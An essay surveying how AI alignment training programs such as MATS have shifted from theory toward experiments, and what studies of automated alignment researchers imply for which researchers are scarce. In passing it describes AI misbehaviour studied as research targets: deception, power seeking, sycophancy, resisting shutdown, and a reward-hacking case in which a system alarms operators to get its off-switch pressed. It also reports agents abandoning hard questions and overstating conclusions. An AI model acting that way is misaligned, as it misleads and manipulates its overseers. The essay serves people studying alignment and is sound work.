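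Computational mechanics concerns what a system has to remember to predict what comes next. Suppose someone secretly picks either a fair coin or one that lands heads 90 percent of the time, and keeps tossing it. A good predictor should start out 50 percent confident that the coin is biased, then move to 64 percent after one head and 76 percent after two. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai report that networks trained only to predict the next piece of text represent beliefs of this kind in their internal activity, arranged in a pattern the mathematics predicts. They want to use this to find out how a network divides the world into parts.

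The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is trying to explain a neural network's behavior from its structure. One way to find out how often two dice add up to more than 10 is to throw them thousands of times. Another is to calculate from their faces that the answer is 1 in 12. ARC's researchers would like to do something like that calculation for neural networks, which could be valuable when a failure is too rare to show up in any practical number of tests. MATS offers a related stream in London for people with strong mathematics. They can work on such estimates or on the general theory of heuristic arguments.

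These approaches partly answer sunwillrise's complaint that alignment theory ignores the systems companies build. It is less clear that they can replace agent foundations. Singular learning theory might help someone find out when a network started to resist being shut down, but it doesn't define what it would mean for a capable agent to accept correction. Someone who cares mainly about that definition can reasonably say that the field has lost the kind of theory it needed, even though it has gained theorists.

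The number of places for newcomers hasn't fallen sharply either. MIRI's summer program had 30 places in 2018. In 2026 AFFINE's seminar also had 30, MATS had theory streams, and Dovetail had trained a few people. The ILIAD conferences and the residency that Iliad runs with Principles of Intelligence have also given mathematicians new ways into the subject since 2018. These programs differ too much in length and content to add up their places, but they make it hard to argue that fewer people a year get some introduction to alignment theory now than in 2018.

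### Academic backgrounds

The evidence on backgrounds is weaker. According to MATS, 28 percent of scholars in winter 2023–24 had a PhD or were studying for one, 30 percent had a master's degree or were working toward one, and 38 percent had only a bachelor's degree or were still in college. About 3 percent had no college education. These figures show how long scholars had studied but don't show which subjects, so a cohort of 63 computer scientists could have the same percentages as one that included linguists and economists.

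MATS has broadened its admission criteria. For winter 2022–23, SERI's ideal applicant knew the basics of alignment and had done technical research, preferably at postgraduate level, in a subject such as machine learning, mathematics, physics or neuroscience. By 2026 MATS was welcoming people from policy, economics, biology and public health, as well as founders and operations staff who had never done research. It considered experience in AI safety helpful but no longer required it.

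MATS's invitation doesn't show who came, but its mentors' careers suggest that the invitation is sincere. MATS lists a protein chemist, a molecular biophysicist and the head of the forecasting site Metaculus among those it has recruited. One biosecurity mentor did a PhD in physics at Princeton and then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, so at least one of the institute's former researchers is now training newcomers, though in a different subject.

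Even the theory track accepts a wide range of people. MATS says its good applicants have included philosophers and economists as well as mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, and that proof that someone can do hard formal work counts for more than their degree. This suits Wentworth, who wanted more people with a physicist's mathematics.

None of this evidence shows that academic backgrounds have narrowed, and they may well have widened. But newcomers probably have less in common before they start than they used to. In 2022 most had read roughly the same introductory material, and SERI was looking for people with a strong motivation to work on alignment. A biologist without that preparation brings knowledge the field lacks, but may need someone to explain why rewarding a system for shutting down doesn't make it safe.

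Some theorists have suggested running MATS in reverse to make better use of outside expertise. Newcomers who know the alignment literature would assist established academics in areas such as information theory, and together they would look for a connection to alignment. The newcomer could point out a well-known flaw in an idea before the academic built a research program on it.

### Ways of working

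Changes in the daily work are easier to see in MATS's own descriptions. In 2022, SERI's scholars trained online for 10 to 20 hours a week for six weeks, or 60 to 120 hours in total, before they started research. Mentors chose the initial research direction, but SERI expected scholars to develop their own as the program went on. People could also apply with a proposal unrelated to any mentor's agenda, although SERI warned that this route would probably be more selective.

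In the largest empirical stream of summer 2026, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched dozens of projects to the fellows, who could also pitch their own. Fellows had about a week to try some projects before stating their preferences. Whoever pitched a project became its main mentor and made the key decisions about it. Another stream, which builds cybersecurity tests, assigned the direction and let fellows choose their tactics. This is probably a good way to learn to carry out a project, but it gives fellows little practice at deciding what the project should be.

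MATS still leaves room for other methods. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, tells applicants he won't assign them a direction because, in his experience, people do better work on something they care about. In the theory track, finding the right mathematical description of a problem is part of the job. Participants in that track must produce a paper, report or other written result by the end. AFFINE's organizers blame this kind of requirement for tying people to a framework too early, but MATS expects many theorists to continue afterwards.

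SERI offered selected scholars a two-month extension, while MATS now offers extensions of 6 to 12 months and accepts about 80 percent of those who apply for one. A fellow who spends the summer on a mentor's experiment could use the extra time to try something more independent, but the extension is mainly for continuing the same project, so it is unclear how many do.

MATS has also added work other than research. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* describes a stream for people who want to start organizations, recruit for them or work as Amplifiers, MATS's term for those who help other people's research grow. Suitable applicants might have helped a startup expand or spent five years at a top consultancy. Overall, newcomers can play more roles in the field than they could in 2022, but it seems to have become rarer for a beginner to be paid to spend a long time confused about a basic question.

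### Which causes fit the dates

The share of MATS mentors studying agency fell from 35 percent (six of 17) to 4 percent (two of 50) because some of those mentors left and MATS recruited many people who worked on other subjects. Either change alone would have reduced the share to 12 percent, so departures and growth contributed about equally. They may have had different causes.

The closure of MIRI's programs does not explain the timing well. MIRI's summer program and its workshops for programmers had both stopped by early 2020. Three years later, in the winter of 2022–23, MATS had more mentors for agency than in any other cohort with a usable count. If the closures had caused a steady decline, that winter should have been a low point. Instead, newcomers interested in MIRI's questions could spend two months with Soares or Kosoy, much longer than MIRI's summer program had lasted.

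Closures could still have had a delayed effect. Someone who would have attended a MIRI program in 2020 might have been ready to mentor by 2025, if Wentworth's estimate of five years to reach a useful idea is about right. The small number of agency mentors in 2026 may partly reflect people who never started, but a list of mentors can't show how many there were.

The sharpest drop came between the winters of 2022–23 and 2023–24, from six to one. SERI's applications had closed on 24 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. During 2023, researchers could download and examine increasingly capable models such as Llama 2, and a student with a modest budget could run experiments that had once needed a company's resources. The new models also made the danger seem closer, which gave people a reason to prefer work that might be useful soon.

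Language models are the best explanation for the growth of experimental work. Even in winter 2022–23, when MATS had the most agency mentors, six of the eight papers it highlights from the cohort are about language models. But they explain the theorists' departures less well, because a new subject for experiments didn't require any theorist to stop teaching.

SERI had told scholars that they could apply afterwards to funders such as the FTX Future Fund for money to work independently. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind that fund, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. A beginner who wanted to spend a year on agent foundations lost a possible source of support, but we can't tell from the dates how much the loss of funding and the release of ChatGPT each contributed to any narrowing.

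Money was still short a year later. MATS couldn't admit as many scholars in winter 2023–24 as its mentors wanted, and it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour to admit about 18 more people. Scholars considered funding a bigger obstacle to an alignment career at the end of the program than at the start, and more than 60 percent considered their publication record an obstacle.

A shortage of money probably favors experiments over theory when funders look at publications. One theoretical paper from the winter 2022–23 cohort studied how to reward forecasters for honest predictions when those predictions affect the outcome, a problem close to Garrabrant's exercises on fixed points. By MATS's count, it has 11 citations. A paper from the same cohort on language models' tendency to agree with their users has 757. Far more people work on language models and can cite the second paper, so the difference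 in citations doesn't necessarily match the difference in usefulness. But applicants who need grants and people choosing a first project will still notice the difference in citations.

Alignment has more funding now, including the £30 million Alignment Project at Britain's AI Security Institute and the government grant that paid for Dovetail's fellowships. If a lack of funding was the main cause, theory should recover. The return of agent foundations to MATS in 2026 is consistent with that, but a simpler explanation could also account for it: Demski became available after he left MIRI.

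Hiring by AI companies is a more plausible explanation for the later years than for the drop itself. In 2022, SERI named 13 organizations where scholars might look for work, including Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as MIRI and several other small groups. By 2026, fellows in MATS's largest empirical stream often went on to Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI, and MIRI had parted with its Agent Foundations team. A newcomer with no strong preference has good reason to train for the jobs that exist, and company researchers who mentor will naturally propose the kinds of projects they know.

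Mentors also changed what they worked on. Hubinger and Shlegeris, who both once worked at MIRI, were among those pitching experimental projects in summer 2026. Alex Turner, known earlier for theorems about why optimal agents tend to seek power, was supervising experiments on trained networks by winter 2022–23. Each such change leaves newcomers with one fewer theorist and one more experimenter to learn from, but counts of mentors who arrive or leave don't capture it.

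But the fall in agency mentors at MATS came mostly from people leaving. At least five of the 17 mentors from winter 2022–23 were on the roster for winter 2026: Turner, Nanda, Ngo, Owain Evans and Victoria Krakovna. None of the six agency mentors the commenter had counted was among the names MATS had announced. If a mentor's subject had made no difference to who stayed, the chance that all five would come from the other 11 would be about 7 percent. That suggests subject may have mattered, but the six could easily have had different reasons for leaving. Soares, for example, worked at an organization that had turned to policy, while Kosoy went on to teach at AFFINE.

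MATS's own choices may matter as much as any of these. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be MATS mentors, and the program ended up with 57. If 20 of the applicants were theorists and MATS chose two, its selection caused the shortage, but not if only two theorists applied. For fellows, too, a theory track with a few places could be turning away dozens of capable mathematicians or struggling to fill those places. MATS probably already has the records to settle this, because people apply to particular tracks and then to particular streams. If it published the number of applications and offers for each track and cohort, funders could see whether they need to find more theorists or more places for the ones already applying.

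## Which researchers are scarce as AI does more of the work?

Even if MATS published its applications and offers, funders would learn how many theorists want places but not how many the field needs. A field with few theorists may do well if it mainly lacks people to run experiments, but badly if AI systems can soon run them and hardly anyone can tell which experiments matter.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

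In 2024 MATS asked AI safety organizations whom they wanted to hire, and sorted researchers into three types to describe the answers.

| Type | Work | Examples MATS gave | How people become one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Creates new research directions by linking theory to experiments | Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger | Years of reading and arguing with other researchers |
| Iterator | Runs many experiments quickly within an existing direction | Ethan Perez, Neel Nanda | Often six months or more of extra training for a capable outsider |
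| Amplifier | Manages people and projects so that others' research grows | None named | Mostly ordinary work experience |

Most Connectors can design and run experiments, according to yams and colleagues, so a theorist like Altair, who has never felt the need to run one, fits the type poorly.

MATS held 31 anonymous interviews of half an hour to two hours each. Safety teams at the big AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to clear it. Organizations approaching 20 employees needed Amplifiers. People who fund independent researchers preferred proposals in a few established directions to proposals in many new ones. Academics also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than the companies did. One interviewee thought plenty of people already had bad ideas, so another "big ideas" person would need really good ones.

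The study was unlikely to find much demand for agent foundations, because it defined technical AI safety as research mainly about current kinds of AI. It did find that far more would-be Connectors were applying to programs like MATS than employers wanted to hire.

It also explained why few programs train Connectors. People get better at reasoning about AI safety by doing it, preferably in conversation with experienced researchers, who have little time. While learning, they may produce almost nothing for years. Most interviewees who discussed it thought that even recognizing a promising Connector took several experts and weeks of conversation.

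### What employers expect next

John Teichman interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. Employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work.

Experienced engineers were already getting more out of AI than junior ones, because they noticed when its code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted such code, and somebody had to rewrite it later. Organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. Teichman describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. He says it includes the ability to choose a project of the right size and set priorities without constant guidance. When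 asked about the 2024 types, he said AI companies now wanted something like a Connector and an Iterator in one person, or at least an Iterator with "extreme research taste".

This forecast is based on a small number of conversations. Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many technical organizations he spoke to. If he spoke to 15, a majority could be as few as eight. MATS also hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up, though the interviewees in that study had disagreed in their predictions anyway.

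Employers' demand also differs from what the field needs, because employers mostly hire for their existing plans. Teichman suggests that training people to set new agendas may help the field more than supplying the Iterators employers currently ask for.

Junior researchers don't seem to be scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Kidd estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, so one year's graduates would equal at least half of the workforce. The 2026 review also finds a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise the graduates, but it relies partly on Teichman's interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

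### When a benchmark defines success

The employers' forecast assumes that AI will be able to run experiments long before it can choose which ones to run. There is good evidence that AI can already do much of the experimental work once someone has defined success.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model with it, received a score and read the other agents' findings before trying again.

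The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior a method closes. If a model is honest 60 percent of the time before training and 80 percent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using their geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes half the gap on each of two benchmarks gets 0.5, while one that closes 90 percent on the first and 10 percent on the second gets only 0.3.

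For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods usually improved models' behavior in longer simulated conversations too, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison with people is less reliable. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't use scores to improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods really closed 20 percent of the gap, and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would still appear to close about 33 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge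 both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas.

They also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. In every run, people had already decided which failure to study and how to measure it. Experienced guidance may add little after that point, but the runs didn't test whether it helps with those earlier decisions.

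The off-switch proposal shows how much can depend on these researchers. A system that gets a large reward for shutting down would score perfectly on a benchmark that counts how often it shuts down on command. Somebody has to think of testing whether the system alarms its operators to get its switch pressed, because an automated researcher could spend a week improving the benchmark score without discovering this.

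The agents also proposed a narrow range of methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 percent used a single family of techniques. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged sufficiently novel, the winning method did much better in simulated conversations about power seeking but worse in those about sycophancy. A field that relies on such agents could therefore end up with less variety unless people deliberately ask for more.

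Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had already reported on Anthropic's research blog that agents outperformed people on another well-specified problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They hoped that handing such problems to agents would free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones.

### When nobody has defined success

Agents do much worse on that vaguer work, judging by two cases. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when a model for analyzing tables receives data unlike what it was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for computing. Researchers who wrote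 the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents completed the engineering almost unaided, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the original authors' early ideas.

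The agents tested the most ambitious of those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and quickly dropped them when they ran into difficulty. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Wentworth describes newcomers who turn away from a hard question within seconds and find a reason afterwards. The agents' behavior looks similar, though the cause may differ.

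Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But these reviewers listed fatal flaws among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A good supervisor would have told the agents which objection meant they should start again.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. They also acknowledge that some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The team repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, but had not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

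The study also had no human comparison group. A beginner given six days and the same question might well have been rejected too. The agents did worse than experts who had spent months on the subject, but they may already do as well as many people who enter training programs.

### Judging proposals

A more direct way to test research taste is to have models choose between proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score AI-written proposals for experiments. The researchers scored them alone, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores clearly differed.

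The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher's scores would agree 77 percent of the time. Because there were so few pairs of proposals, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

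Human researchers didn't do much better at first, agreeing with one another only 53 percent of the time before the discussions. A newcomer who copies a mentor's taste may therefore be copying preferences that most other experts don't share. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly about. This figure compares researchers from different pairs, so the increase can't come only from partners persuading each other. Some of it comes from leaving out the less confident judgements, but the result is still consistent with MATS's view that people develop judgement by arguing with one another.

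The models judged without any such discussion, which makes the gap between 60 and 77 percent harder to interpret. All the proposals were for experiments, and nobody ran them to see which succeeded, so a model with good taste could still score badly if the researchers were wrong.

### Will the training pay off in time?

If AI takes over well-specified work and remains poor at the rest, people who can frame problems will become scarcer. David Africa, an alignment researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute, makes this case in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). In March he predicted that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He expected it to roughly double people's productivity at turning vague worries into precise questions, and to do no more than that for 18 months. His team was still looking for the right questions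 on three of its five research agendas. He wanted funders to stop paying for capacity to run experiments and invest heavily in people with good taste. On this view, the 2025 dispute over whether the field lacks ideas or people to execute them would soon be over, because AI would do most of the execution.

Africa later graded one of the two papers for Kirgis and colleagues, so the study isn't a fully independent check on his prediction.

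He also guessed that AI would take over mathematical work 6 to 12 months later than experimental work, which would give theorists a little longer. But AI was already improving quickly at mathematics. In March he put the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, at 37.5 percent, up from about 10 percent a few months earlier. Even if AI could prove any theorem about agents that are indifferent to being shut down, people might still have to ask whether indifference is the right goal.

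Alternatively, AI may soon learn to frame problems too, which Africa considers possible. Computers might be able to reproduce taste by searching through enough options, and better ways of checking claims about alignment would give AI the feedback it now lacks. Baig and colleagues also think future models could close the gap they found. If that happens within a few years, someone who starts a long training now may finish too late to be useful.

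A trainee's useful working life is roughly the time until AI takes over the skill, minus the time needed to learn it. Suppose an Iterator needs six months of training and a Connector needs the five years Wentworth estimated. If AI takes over experiments in two years and framing in ten, the Iterator has 1.5 useful years and the Connector has five, though the Connector would have none if AI took over framing in four years.

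Uncertainty about when AI will take over framing favors training at least some Connectors. If it is equally likely to happen in four years or in 15, a Connector can expect five useful years on average, still more than the Iterator. But this calculation treats all years as equally valuable. If dangerous systems arrive in 2029, a researcher who is ready in 2031 can't help make them safe, no matter how long the skill stays useful.

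Faster training would change the answer. If a summer in Wentworth's MATS stream saved people three years, as he believed, a Connector would need two years of training instead of five, and would have two useful years even if AI took over framing in four. Short deadlines therefore favor programs that can teach judgement faster, and recruiting experienced mathematicians or scientists who already have much of the training, over paying beginners to spend five years finding their own way.

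People with good judgement might remain useful even after AI could frame problems, because somebody would have to decide whether to trust its answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI-run alignment research could contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. According to a summary on the website of Britain's AI Security Institute, optimizing agents' work to satisfy human reviewers tends to leave the mistakes they are least likely to catch. The agents may also make mistakes unlike those people make, or rely on arguments nobody can evaluate. Training more human judges would help with unfamiliar mistakes but not with arguments that no human can understand.

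Repeating the study by Kirgis and colleagues with newer models and a dozen or more questions would help settle which forecast is right. Some of the questions should be conceptual, such as what it would mean for a capable agent to accept correction. The case for training Connectors would be stronger if the agents still did flawless engineering but chose poor directions. It would be weaker if expert graders who didn't know which papers came from AI began to accept the agents' work, especially if the agents had framed the question better than the original authors did.

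Researchers could also repeat the comparison by Chen and colleagues on problems without benchmarks, giving some agents a direction chosen by an experienced person and letting others choose their own. If human direction made no difference there either, it would be hard to justify training people for five years to provide it.

By the end of 2027, MATS will be able to check its interviewees' forecast by asking how many Connectors they have hired. Employers may still prefer people who will carry out their existing plans, so a low number wouldn't mean that the field didn't need Connectors.
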